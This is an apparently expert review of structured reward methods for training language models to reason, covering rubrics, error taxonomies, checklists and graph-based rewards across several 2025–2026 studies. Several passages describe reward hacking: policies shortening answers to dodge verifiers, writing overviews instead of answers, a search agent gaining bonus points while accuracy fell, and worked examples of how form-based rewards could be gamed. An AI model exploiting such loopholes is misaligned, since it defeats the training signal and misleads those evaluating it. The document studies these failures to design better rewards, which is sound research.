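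If both policies attempted the same questions, rubric training produced 21% more sound solutions but did not reduce the number of unsound ones. The share of correct answers that relied on unsound reasoning fell by about four points, which could be due to chance. The rubric-trained policy probably solved some harder problems, where unsound reasoning is more common, so this comparison may hide some improvement on easier ones. Still, the human labels are stronger evidence that the policy solved more problems properly than that it stopped taking invalid shortcuts.

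According to the labels, Gemini rejected 17% of the sound solutions from the rubric-trained policy and 16% of those from the outcome-trained policy. It approved 8 unsound solutions from the outcome-trained policy but only 1 from the rubric-trained policy, so these mistaken approvals probably made the rubric's advantage in Verified Pass@1024 look smaller.

Gemini's own counts of particular flaws suggest a much larger change.

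| Kind of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, while irrelevant errors became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to more detailed solutions, which create more opportunities for mistakes. In one problem, a three-move process is applied to a point six times, and the solver has to find where the point started. The outcome-trained policy counted each move as a full application of the process, so it undid the process only twice. Its answer was still correct because applying the process twice returns every point to its original position. The rubric-trained policy proved this fact and used it, then made an arithmetic error in an unnecessary check.

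However, the researchers left out every solution that Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because they reasoned that the rubric reward could not have corrected those flaws. This probably favors the policy trained on those scores. Suppose each policy wrote 100 solutions with miracle steps, and Gemini gave full marks to 20 from the outcome-trained policy and 60 from the rubric-trained policy. The researchers would count 80 and 40, even though the flaw was equally common in both. A perfect score also does not guarantee that a solution is sound, since 17.6% of the solutions that the small reward model scored 10 were unsound. The 71% figure is therefore probably too high, though the published data are not enough to work out by how much.

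Rubric training also made solutions longer. Mang and colleagues argue that the policy was not gaining reward through verbosity, because longer solutions were less likely to pass verification (a correlation of −0.24). But solutions to hard problems tend to be longer and less often correct, so the correlation would probably be negative even if verbosity did earn reward. Padding a fixed set of solutions and scoring them again would be a better test.

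### Unequal baselines

The two rewards in this experiment differed in information as well as form. The outcome reward used only each problem's final answer, while the rubric reward also used a much larger model's knowledge of what a solution needs. A rubric can help because of this extra information, even if dividing the assessment into criteria adds nothing.

In the bicarbonate example, the rubric states the correct dose, so a verifier can check the dose even if it could not have produced it. Suppose training with such a rubric raises a policy's accuracy from 50% to 60%. If training with a verifier that has the reference answer but no rubric would also raise it to 60%, the gain can't be attributed to the rubric's structure.

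Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the rubric format from Gemini's ability. They considered having Gemini score solutions without rubrics but judged it too expensive, because scoring every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls per problem. A cheaper control would have been to have Gemini score whole solutions without the rubrics. Gemini had already scored the same solutions with rubrics to create the reward model's training data, and repeating this without them would have cost about the same.

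Their comparison of taxonomies and rubrics has a similar problem. They gave an ordinary Qwen3-4B model descriptions of the six flaws and asked it to find unsound solutions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.549, compared with 0.693 for the rubric reward model and 0.381 for a PRM. But only the rubric reward model was trained on Gemini's scores, so the result does not show that rubrics are inherently better than taxonomies.

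*AutoRubric* (2026) avoids relying on a stronger teacher by building each rubric from the steps that recur in the policy's own successful attempts at a problem. It then combines the rubric score with an outcome reward. It reports gains in accuracy and in the faithfulness of reasoning about images and text. Doing without the teacher removes one source of extra information, but a shortcut that appears in most successful attempts could end up in the rubric.

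Three other training comparisons help separate these effects. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave a verifier descriptions of errors the policy had made. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a single overall grade. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used checklists to train models to follow instructions. The table compares each structured reward with its closest baseline.

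| Study | Closest baseline | Same verifier | Same information | Similar computation | Test resembled the training criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Answer checker | No | No, Gemini added guidance on method | No, a model also graded each solution | Partly, Gemini looked for the same flaws |
| Weir and colleagues | One correct-or-incorrect verdict | Yes | No, the error list drew on correct answers | Yes, similar time per step | No, a program checked answers |
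| Gunjal and colleagues | One grade with a reference answer | Yes | Mostly, but another model wrote the rubrics | Yes, apart from writing the rubrics | Yes for medicine, no for science |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | One overall score | Yes | No, checklists drew on sample answers | No, each checklist item needed its own scores | Yes on two of five benchmarks |

All four studies trained Qwen models, and none included a run with random rewards, which can considerably raise the accuracy of some Qwen models. Comparing two rewards on the same policy partly controls for this effect, but the results may not hold for other models.

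### Correct answers with a taxonomy of known errors

Weir and colleagues call their list of errors a rubric, but it works as a taxonomy because the same categories apply to many problems. They built it from the mistakes of a Qwen3-4B policy first trained to imitate 1,600 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of high-school and competition problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared 200 of the policy's wrong solutions with the correct answers. It described each error, gave it a keyword, and explained how to recognize it.

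The policy then trained on 1,400 problems with DAPO. A smaller model, Amazon's Nova Lite, chose the keywords relevant to each solution and checked the solution for the errors listed under them. The reward was 0 if any error applied and 1 otherwise. In the baseline run, Nova Lite had no list and judged only whether the answer was likely to be correct. The table gives each policy's accuracy on 340 new problems, as checked by a program.

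| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5.5% |
| Nova Lite, no error list | 10.5% |
| Nova Lite with error list | 15.2% |
| Answer checker | 16.1% |
| Error list plus a penalty for very short answers | 19.9% |

The error list improved accuracy by 4.7 points, or about 16 problems, and nearly matched the answer checker. Because a program checked the final answers, the policy couldn't have achieved this by writing in a style that a grader liked. The program did not check the reasoning, though, so some of the extra correct answers may have come from unsound solutions. Chance alone could produce a difference of two or three points on a test of this size. Weir and colleagues also tested each run every ten steps and reported its best result, which tends to overstate every run's accuracy.

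The penalty for very short answers added another 4.7 points, as much as the error list had. The policy's answers had become much shorter during training, probably because a short answer contains fewer errors for a verifier to find. The researchers don't report runs that combine the penalty with the other rewards, so the 19.9% result doesn't show that the error list is better than an answer checker.

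A separate test suggests that the error list helped partly by making the verifier stricter. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With the list, it rejected 61% of wrong solutions, up from 16% without it. However, its reported balanced accuracy implies that it accepted only 56% of correct solutions, down from 92%.

A stricter verifier can still provide a better training signal. If these rates applied to a policy that is correct 5.5% of the time, the expected advantage of a correct solution in a large group would exceed that of a wrong one by 0.21 without the list and by 0.35 with it. The gap is smaller without the list because the verifier then accepts nearly everything, so most of the variation in its reward has little to do with correctness.

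Strictness alone probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. Weir and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a verdict without the list, including showing the verifier only part of the solution. The best reached 54.8% balanced accuracy in mathematics, compared with 58.6% with the list. However, the researchers did not train policies with any of these five alternatives. The benefit also depends on the verifier. When Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the lists, balanced accuracy rose slightly in mathematics but fell from 63.4% to 53.6% in software engineering.

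The method needed correct answers for 200 wrong solutions, while the answer checker needed them for all 1,400 training problems. Needing fewer answers would be useful where they are hard to obtain. The comparison does not include the 1,600 worked solutions that the policy had imitated beforehand.

Weir and colleagues repeated the comparison on SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real software problems. With the error list, the policy solved 2 of 80 test problems and produced 16 patches that ran without an execution error. The baseline run solved none and produced 2 such patches. Patches that run are not necessarily correct, and two solved problems are too few to show better reasoning about software.

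### Rubrics with and without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies that help separate the value of a rubric from that of a reference answer. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on another 1,000. In all four runs below, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10. When a run used both a rubric and a reference answer, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference, but GPT-4o-mini had only the rubric.

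| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points in the runs without reference answers and 4.2 points in the runs with them. The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, nearly as much as the rubric alone. Much of the 12.0-point difference between the lowest and highest scores therefore came from the reference answers, which a verifier could have used without a rubric.

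But the rubrics were useful even when a more capable model didn't write them. When GPT-4o-mini, which was also the verifier, wrote them without reference answers, the policy scored 32.7%. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 31.9%. Both scores are well above the 23.9% for a plain grade, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain the whole gain.

The rubrics may still have helped by giving the verifier the results of extra computation. A model that writes a rubric first works out what a good answer should contain, whereas GPT-4o-mini was instructed to begin its response with the rating when giving a plain grade. A fairer baseline would let the verifier write notes about each question before grading any answers. If unstructured notes worked as well as rubrics, the benefit would come from preparation rather than from the rubric's structure.

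In the main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues obtained their best overall results by showing the verifier the whole rubric and asking for one grade. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion did less well, so scoring the criteria separately was not the source of the gain either. Poorly chosen weights may explain the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that asking a series of narrow questions keeps the verifier's general impression of a response from influencing the reward.

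The benefit also varied between verifiers. When the researchers trained policies on synthetic medical rubrics, the rubrics raised the final score by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.1 with the 14-billion version and 4.7 with the 7-billion version. Small verifiers may benefit more, but the pattern is uneven enough that differences of a point or two could be chance.

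HealthBench scores are also weak evidence of better reasoning. The benchmark gives credit for meeting individual criteria, as the training rewards did, and GPT-4o-mini graded both. A policy can score higher by including more of the facts and warnings that medical rubrics usually mention. Including them may help patients, but it doesn't show that the policy's arguments became more valid. Judges that don't see the rubric sometimes rate rubric-trained policies worse, so a test with criteria similar to the training rubrics could miss a decline in quality.

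Gunjal and colleagues tested the policies trained on science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that does not involve rubrics. The best rubric reward beat the plain grade by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% for the medical policies on HealthBench. If the plain grade had given 35% accuracy, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 percentage points. They ran the test ten times with the answer options in different orders, but this only measures how much one trained policy's answers vary, and repeated training runs might differ by more. As in the mathematics experiment by Weir and colleagues, a correct choice does not show that the reasoning was sound.

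### Checklists for following instructions

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether checklists help a model meet all the requests in a prompt. To write the checklists, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first read several answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. It then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. For requirements such as using a certain word, they also ran a small program.

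The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. DPO leaves less room for reward hacking than GRPO does. In early experiments, some policies still learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers changed every checklist to require that the response address the request directly.

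The table compares checklists with an overall score from the same 72-billion-parameter model and with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style and the AlpacaEval scores for length.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
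| Overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

Checklists did better than the overall score on all five benchmarks. They also beat both reward models on the three benchmarks that test detailed instructions. Both reward models beat checklists on AlpacaEval, which covers general requests, and Skywork also came first on Arena-Hard. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds more clearly for following detailed instructions than for general usefulness.

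InFoBench and FollowBench also assess individual requirements, which gives a policy trained with checklists an advantage. IFEval checks requirements with programs, and on it the trained policy gained only 0.1 points over the untrained policy under strict scoring and 2.3 under looser scoring. None of these benchmarks tests whether an argument is valid.

In one variant, the checklist writer saw only the instruction and no sample answers, and the policy scored 84.3 on InFoBench, 72.8 on FollowBench and 69.5 on IFEval. Compared with the overall score, the InFoBench gain remained intact, but the FollowBench gain fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points and the IFEval gain from 3.7 to 0.6. Seeing how answers fail therefore seems to have contributed much of the improvement on FollowBench and IFEval.

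The researchers also used more computation for checklists, because they collected 25 scores for each item but only 25 per answer for the overall score. For a five-item checklist, collecting five scores per item would make the totals equal. Policies trained with five scores per item did about as well on InFoBench and IFEval as those trained with 25, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the InFoBench gain. With fewer scores, the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

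Viswanathan and colleagues picked a few examples to illustrate how checklists might reduce both faults described at the start. They did not measure how often either fault occurs. For two reasonable sentences using the word "dense", Skywork gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist scores were 97.3 and 96.6. The 72-billion-parameter model gave both sentences an overall score of 100, so it was not oversensitive to wording in this case. But it also gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. With a checklist, the same model gave them 95.2 and 0.

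## Ablations that remove or isolate reward categories

An ablation removes or changes one part of a structured reward and measures the effect, to find out which parts matter. Comparing the whole reward with a simpler one can't show this. If a taxonomy improves reasoning because of what its categories describe, removing or replacing those categories should undo the improvement.

### What each kind of ablation can show

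| Change to the reward | What worse results would suggest | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one category | The remaining categories don't replace it | Overlapping categories can hide each other's effects |
| Keep only one category | That category is not enough | One category produces more tied scores |
| Drop all the structure | The categories help, or the information in them does | The simpler reward may also contain less information |
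| Replace the categories with arbitrary ones | The content of the categories matters | Arbitrary categories may separate answers less |

Overlap between reward categories is a common problem when researchers drop one category at a time. For example, one category might penalize invalid steps and another unjustified ones. An answer that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by canceling the sixes fails both, so it still ranks below a valid answer when researchers drop either category. Each ablation would suggest that the dropped category was unimportant, although dropping both would remove the penalty.

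An ablation can replace the taxonomy's categories with arbitrary ones unrelated to reasoning, such as "has an even number of sentences", while keeping the number of verdicts, the weights and the scoring formula the same. This control matters because even random rewards can raise the accuracy of some Qwen models. If a policy improved just as much with arbitrary categories, the taxonomy's content could not explain the improvement.

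### A taxonomy for legal answers

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, tested categories one at a time for answers to Chinese legal questions. Legal experts listed the requirements of a good answer, then compared models' answers with reference answers to find common errors. The resulting taxonomy has three main categories:

- Style covers legal vocabulary, subjective words, connections between sentences, sentence structure and word combinations.
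- Element covers the people and organizations involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
- Chain covers the order, completeness, correctness and non-redundancy of the reasoning.

The Style reward is designed to score surface features. A program compares the answer with statistics from 1,000 real court judgments, including the frequency of each legal term, average sentence length (64.7 characters) and recurring sequences of three to six words. The program doesn't use the question, so an answer about the wrong case could get a high Style score.

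For Element, the verifier is a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores each of the four subcategories from 0 to 1. It is instructed to give very low scores to vague appeals to "relevant law" and the highest scores to answers that name the law, the article and the content of the rule. The verifier sees no reference answer, so it must judge on its own whether the cited article applies.

If the task prescribes certain reasoning steps, a program scores the chain by checking for missing, misplaced or repeated steps. Otherwise, a language model scores it by listing defects under the four subcategories, reporting each defect only once.

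These scores often tie, even when the answers differ in quality, so Cai and colleagues trained reward models, called LexRM, to make finer distinctions. They had five language models answer each question, used the rubrics to score the answers, and paired answers with different scores. They discarded questions on which all five answers tied. For each main category, they then trained a separate LexRM to rate the higher-scoring answer in each pair above the other.

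A LexRM outputs decimals, so it can rank answers that the rubric scores equally. The rubric doesn't determine which of these answers is better, so their ranking depends on features that predicted preferences elsewhere in the LexRM's data, which could include length and phrasing. Taking answers from five models reduces the influence of any one model's style, but it doesn't rule out a preference that applies to answers from all five.

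### Choosing answers with one category at a time

The category ablations in *LexReward* used the rubric to select the highest-scoring of five models' answers to each test question, without training any policies. The table shows how well the selected answers did when the rubric used only one subcategory.

| Element subcategory | Score | Chain subcategory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average answer) | 49.63 | None (average answer) | 45.41 |
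| Subjects (people and organizations) | 49.57 | Order | 46.25 |
| Facts | 51.33 | Non-redundancy | 46.43 |
| Decisions | 55.72 | Correctness | 46.77 |
| Statutes | 59.95 | Completeness | 47.43 |
| All four | 60.27 | All four | 47.80 |

Using all four subcategories gave the best score for both Element and Chain, but only narrowly. Statutes alone provided 97% of the improvement over the average Element answer, and completeness alone provided 85% of the improvement for Chain. The remaining differences of 0.32 and 0.37 points are small enough to be due to chance. Combining style measures also gave only a small gain in a test of telling real legal text from a model's version. The vocabulary measures were right 76.5% of the time, the sentence measures 77.5%, and both together 79.0%.

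Scoring answers on an irrelevant category can be worse than not scoring them at all. When the Element rubric considered only subjects, 7.6% of the chosen answers predicted the correct prison term, compared with 28.5% of answers on average. Identifying the parties helps little in predicting a prison term, and rewarding it may have favored a model that was poor at that prediction. The full rubric, which combines categories, avoided this problem and chose correctly 33.1% of the time.

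The results for financial calculations suggest that the subcategory scores are not fully separate. Selecting answers by any one of the four scores gave a correct answer about 93% of the time, compared with an average of 84%. It would be odd if identifying the parties predicted a correct calculation as well as stating the right decision does. The verifier is prompted for all four scores at once, so its overall judgment of an answer may affect each of them.

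Cai and colleagues also tried general reward models, which had no legal taxonomy. A Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B scored 68.04 on Element, compared with 66.32 for the Element LexRM and 60.27 for the rubric. On Chain it scored 50.19, just below the LexRM's 50.46. A Llama-based Skywork model was much weaker on Element (57.64) but nearly as good on Chain (49.83). A reward model can therefore choose good legal answers without the taxonomy, although the LexRM models needed much less training data than the Skywork models.

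### The legal taxonomy in training

The training experiments tested each main category separately. Qwen3-8B first trained to imitate high-scoring answers to 1,000 questions, then trained with GRPO on another 1,000. For each category, one GRPO run used that category's LexRM and the other used a rule-based reward. For Element and Chain, the rule-based reward checked the final answer, and for Style it measured overlap with a reference text.

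| Stage or reward | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| After imitation | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| GRPO with rule-based reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The clearest result is in Element, where the LexRM policy scored 5.80 points higher than the rule-based policy. The test compares final answers with references, so a verifier's preference for a writing style did not affect the scores. Almost half of the difference came from financial calculations, on which the rule-based policy fell from 81.8% after imitation to 75.8%, while the LexRM policy rose to 89.8%.

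The evidence for Chain, the category closest to reasoning structure, is weaker. Imitation produced most of the improvement, and GRPO with the LexRM added only 0.41 points. The LexRM policy scored 1.11 points higher than the rule-based policy, partly because the rule-based policy got worse during GRPO. GPT-4o graded this test.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from dividing the reward into dimensions. Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because the LexRM also gave finer scores than the rules and was trained on the judgments of another language model. Training a policy with the Qwen-based Skywork model, which they did not do, would have been a fairer test, because that model also gives fine-grained scores and selected Element answers better than the LexRM did.

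The paper also did not train a policy on all three categories together. It merged the three LexRM models by adding their parameter changes, but the merged model selected worse answers than the separate models. Its Chain score was 46.84, only 1.43 points above the average answer. A taxonomy may therefore be useful one category at a time but hard to combine into a single reward.

### Dividing the same signals into criteria

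*Rubric as Reward* (2026), which has a similar title to the earlier paper by Gunjal and colleagues, compares structured and unstructured rewards more directly. It describes a rubric with five criteria for logic problems. Programs can check three of them: whether the final answer is correct, whether each step is valid according to the theorem prover Z3, and whether the answer follows the required format. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgment.

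The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 difficult problems. A rubric of machine-checkable criteria gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, 6.6 points (11 problems) above the baseline. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, so chance could explain the gain.

Another condition combined the same verification signals into one composite reward, and it did worse than the separate criteria. The paper concludes that the structure of a reward matters independently of its content. However, ordinary GRPO uses only the total reward, so if both versions added the same checks with the same weights, every advantage would be identical. The two versions must have combined the checks differently or normalized them separately.

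The composite may have been all-or-nothing, like the grouped criteria described earlier. If so, the separate criteria would have helped because they gave partial credit, not because of their names or categories.

The study also found that policies with nearly the same accuracy could score quite differently across the rubric's criteria. Training raised scores on the machine-checkable criteria but lowered them on the judgment-based ones, an effect the paper calls an "optimization tax". Measuring each category separately can therefore reveal a decline that accuracy does not show, even if using those categories as a reward adds little.

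### Rewards based on the form of the reasoning

Running a verifier on every criterion takes a lot of compute. Several 2026 methods instead calculate a reward from the form of the reasoning, such as how its steps connect or how its topics change.

*StaRPO* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as an embedding, a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It adds two terms to an outcome reward, both describing the path through these points. Local consistency measures whether successive moves go in similar directions. Path efficiency divides the straight-line distance between the first and last points by the total distance traveled.

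With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 41.1%, under GRPO with only the outcome reward, to 45.3%. Process accuracy, which measures solutions without detected logical errors, rose from 38.7% to 44.9%. In an ablation on two benchmarks, removing either structural term lowered both measures. Removing local consistency lowered process accuracy substantially, but Zhang and colleagues published the ablation results only as a plot.

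Process accuracy never exceeds final-answer accuracy in *StaRPO*'s results, so it seems to count only correct answers. If so, the share of correct answers with a detected error fell from 5.7% to 1.0%. In the mathematics experiment by Mang and colleagues, people judged more than a third of the correct answers from both policies combined to be unsound. The models and problems differ, but *StaRPO*'s process accuracy probably misses many kinds of error. The paper focuses on reasoning that drifts off topic, skips steps or repeats them, and these faults may be easier to see than a false assumption.

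Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, make the structure explicit. Their policy writes each step as a node in a graph, labels its function and lists the earlier nodes it depends on. A program then scores five properties:

- whether labels and dependencies follow the format rules
- whether the graph is in one connected piece
- how much of the text lies on paths between the starting information and the answer
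- whether any such path exists (reachability)
- what share of the nodes lead to the answer (reverse search)

The table shows ablations with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

| Training | MATH-500 | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of graph-style solutions only | 81.60% | 40.00% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 88.75% | 43.80% |
| Full method | 91.20% | 46.67% |
| Without reachability | 87.45% | 40.15% |
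| Without reachability and reverse search | 83.12% | 35.80% |
| Without the correctness gate | 84.15% | 32.50% |

Removing the reachability and reverse search rewards lowered AIME accuracy by 10.9 points, although the full method was only 2.9 points better than ordinary GRPO, which apparently used none of the graph rewards. Without those two rewards, the policy did worse on the AIME than it had before reinforcement learning, so the remaining graph rewards, which cover format and concise connections, seem to have done more harm than good on their own.

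One possible reason is that removing a term gives the others more influence. If all five terms had equal weight, the three remaining ones would go from 60% of the graph reward to 100%. This is the closest example here of a reward that became more superficial after an ablation, but the study measured accuracy and did not test whether the reduced reward became more sensitive to wording.

A separate ablation removed the two terms that discourage disconnected or unproductive reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME fell from 46.67% to 43.25%, while average solution length rose from 7,040 to 22,500 tokens. The terms mainly made solutions shorter, which is useful even if the reasoning is no sounder.

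### A structure reward without correct answers

*SARL* shows that a form-based reward can raise accuracy without any check of the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, split a policy's thinking into steps, group steps with similar embeddings, and connect two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The resulting graph earns

reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbors are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of connections on the shortest route between two groups. The reward is higher for graphs with tight clusters and short routes, a pattern that earlier studies had associated with accurate reasoning.

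The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.51% |
| Correct answers | 71.66% |
| Low uncertainty across outputs (EMPO) | 71.45% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 71.12% |
| Short routes only | 70.96% |
| Clustering only | 71.97% |
| Both structure terms | 72.16% |

Keeping only the clustering term preserved almost all of the gain. More importantly, EMPO and TTRL came within about a point of the full reward, though they use neither correct answers nor the structure of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues report single runs and don't claim that small differences are statistically significant. The experiment shows that a large improvement can occur with the structure reward, but not that the improvement required it.

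The result also depended on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rewarding correct answers raised average accuracy by 4.64 points, while the structure reward raised it by 1.95. After GRPO training with the structure reward, Qwen3-4B's score on the open-ended requests in WildBench rose by 9.10 points when GPT-4o graded the answers, but by only 1.82 when Claude-5-sonnet did.

### Whether a policy can imitate the form

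A policy can satisfy each of these form-based rewards without reasoning correctly. In the graph format used by Liu and colleagues, the policy writes the list of dependencies. Suppose it starts with the fraction 16/64, notes that both numbers contain a 6, cancels the sixes, and gets 1/4, writing each step as a node. If each node after the first lists the previous one as its parent, the graph is connected, the answer is reachable, and every node leads to it. The program never checks whether the content of one node follows from another.

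The path efficiency term in *StaRPO* has a simpler loophole. With two steps, the direct route and the actual route are identical, so efficiency is 1 regardless of the steps' content. Efficiency also tends to fall as a solution gains steps. If the embeddings of K steps were scattered at random in a high-dimensional space, efficiency would be about 1/(K − 1), or 0.25 for five steps and 0.11 for ten. A policy could therefore raise this term by combining or omitting steps.

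In SARL's mathematics experiments, the number of groups is about the square root of the number of steps. A nine-step answer could repeatedly recall a fact, do a calculation and announce a check. If the program put these into three groups, all three would be connected, C and L would both be 1, and the answer would get the maximum reward of 1, even if every fact and calculation were wrong. Layout can also affect the reward, because SARL uses the model's formatting, such as line breaks, to separate steps.

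Wang and colleagues tested whether stronger selection for the reward would expose such answers. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME and checked the one with the highest structure reward. For the trained policy, the chosen solution's accuracy was 41.9% with one sample, 59.4% with 32 and 60.0% with 256. Accuracy did not collapse, but it barely changed beyond 32 samples while the chosen solutions' reward kept rising, from 0.71 to 0.82, so additional reward no longer predicted correctness.

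For the untrained policy, selection from 256 samples reached 50.0%, equal to the share of problems with at least one correct sample. This is surprisingly good for a reward that can't check the content, and answer length may partly explain it. The untrained policy's AIME answers averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the 8,192-token limit used in training. If testing used a similar limit, many attempts probably ended before reaching an answer, and a reward that favored completed reasoning would also favor correct solutions. All four GRPO rewards shortened answers on average, so learning to finish in time might explain some of their similar gains.

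Only 0.14% of the trained policy's AIME solutions had fully connected graphs, so the policy had not adopted the simplest exploit. But the rate at which it returned to earlier kinds of step rose from 0.20 to 0.44. These returns could be useful checking or empty repetition, and the graph alone doesn't show which.

### Summed and gated rewards

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that seems to have made up for worse answers by earning points for its behavior. Its reward was an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer, plus a bonus for using retrieved text, minus penalties for cost, repeated searches and invalid commands.

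On held-out questions, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference 26.8% of the time around step 500 but 19.9% by step 1,000, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. Training collapsed around step 1,302 as answers became too long. Doubling the maximum length only postponed the collapse to about step 1,416.

Verma then made the other terms depend on the F1 score:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

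where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

With this gate, a completely wrong answer receives no bonus and no penalties, so this reward can't train the policy to search less on questions it never answers correctly.

In a later ablation, removing the gate made performance worse but did not cause a collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, and Verma stopped that run around step 600. One explanation is that the extra terms still score answers differently when F1 scores them the same. Almost any term that varies between answers could do this, so the result does not show that these particular behaviors mattered. The runs meant to remove individual behavior terms are incomplete. The run without the bonus for using retrieved text ran out of memory, the one without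 the cost penalty is on hold, and the one without the repetition penalty has not started.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. This gap of about 7.7 points is larger than the 6.9-point drop attributed to reward hacking, so the drop is good evidence only if the same procedure produced both of the accuracy figures being compared.

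Liu and colleagues use a stricter gate. In a group of answers, a correct one starts with an advantage of 1 minus the group's accuracy, and a wrong one starts with the negative of the group's accuracy. Structure can then only raise the advantage of a correct answer whose graph is better than average, or lower that of a wrong answer whose graph is worse than average.

If two correct answers have graph scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have the same scores, the correct answers get advantages of +0.7 and +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5 and −0.7. A good graph can't make a wrong answer more likely. But if every answer in the group is correct, the starting advantages are all zero, and the graph scores alone determine which answers training reinforces. A tidy graph containing the cancelled sixes could then receive a higher advantage than a valid but less tidy solution.

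Removing this gate reduced AIME accuracy from 46.67% to 32.50%, the lowest result after reinforcement learning in that study. But Liu and colleagues removed it by replacing their whole advantage calculation with GRPO's, which also restored division by the standard deviation, so the gate's removal may not account for the whole drop.

Summing rewards is not always this harmful. Wang and colleagues trained with an equal mix of correctness and structure rewards. With GRPO, the mix scored 71.58%, almost the same as correctness alone. With PPO, it scored 71.06%, compared with 70.18% for correctness alone. A gate probably matters most when a policy can raise its structure score more easily than its accuracy.

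### Confounds and the missing control

Removing reward categories can make scores tie more often. If a policy meets a single yes-or-no criterion 90% of the time, all the scores will tie in 43% of groups of eight responses, as with a right-or-wrong reward. With four such criteria that are independent and equally weighted, only about 3% of groups will tie. A policy trained on just one criterion would therefore lose many more groups to ties, even if the other three didn't measure reasoning.

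The overall scale of the reward can also matter. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a change in scale that affects the whole reward, but the gated method of Liu and colleagues does not divide by it. If removing a graph term also reduced the range of the graph score, structure would have less effect on the advantages. Researchers can separate this effect from the loss of the category by rescaling the remaining terms to match the original spread.

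Keeping only one category may also make the reward noisier, because it reduces the number of verifier calls. Asking the remaining question four times would be a fairer comparison. This problem applies less to the Element rubric in *LexReward*, which gets its four scores from one response.

Small tests and single training runs make all these problems harder to detect. One question on the 2024 AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the full graph method's advantage over ordinary GRPO. Averaging 16 attempts per question reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another training run or set of questions.

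*LexReward*, *StaRPO*, *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, *SARL* and Verma do not report training with arbitrary categories. In an accidental comparison in *LexReward*, judging only the parties led to poor predictions of prison terms. This suggests that category content matters for selecting answers, but it does not show how a policy would respond during training.

The control would be easy to run for some of these rewards. In SARL, researchers could shuffle the steps before building the graph. Each step would keep its wording and group, but the connections between steps would no longer reflect the argument. For a rubric, researchers could grade each answer using criteria that come from a different prompt but produce a similar spread of scores.

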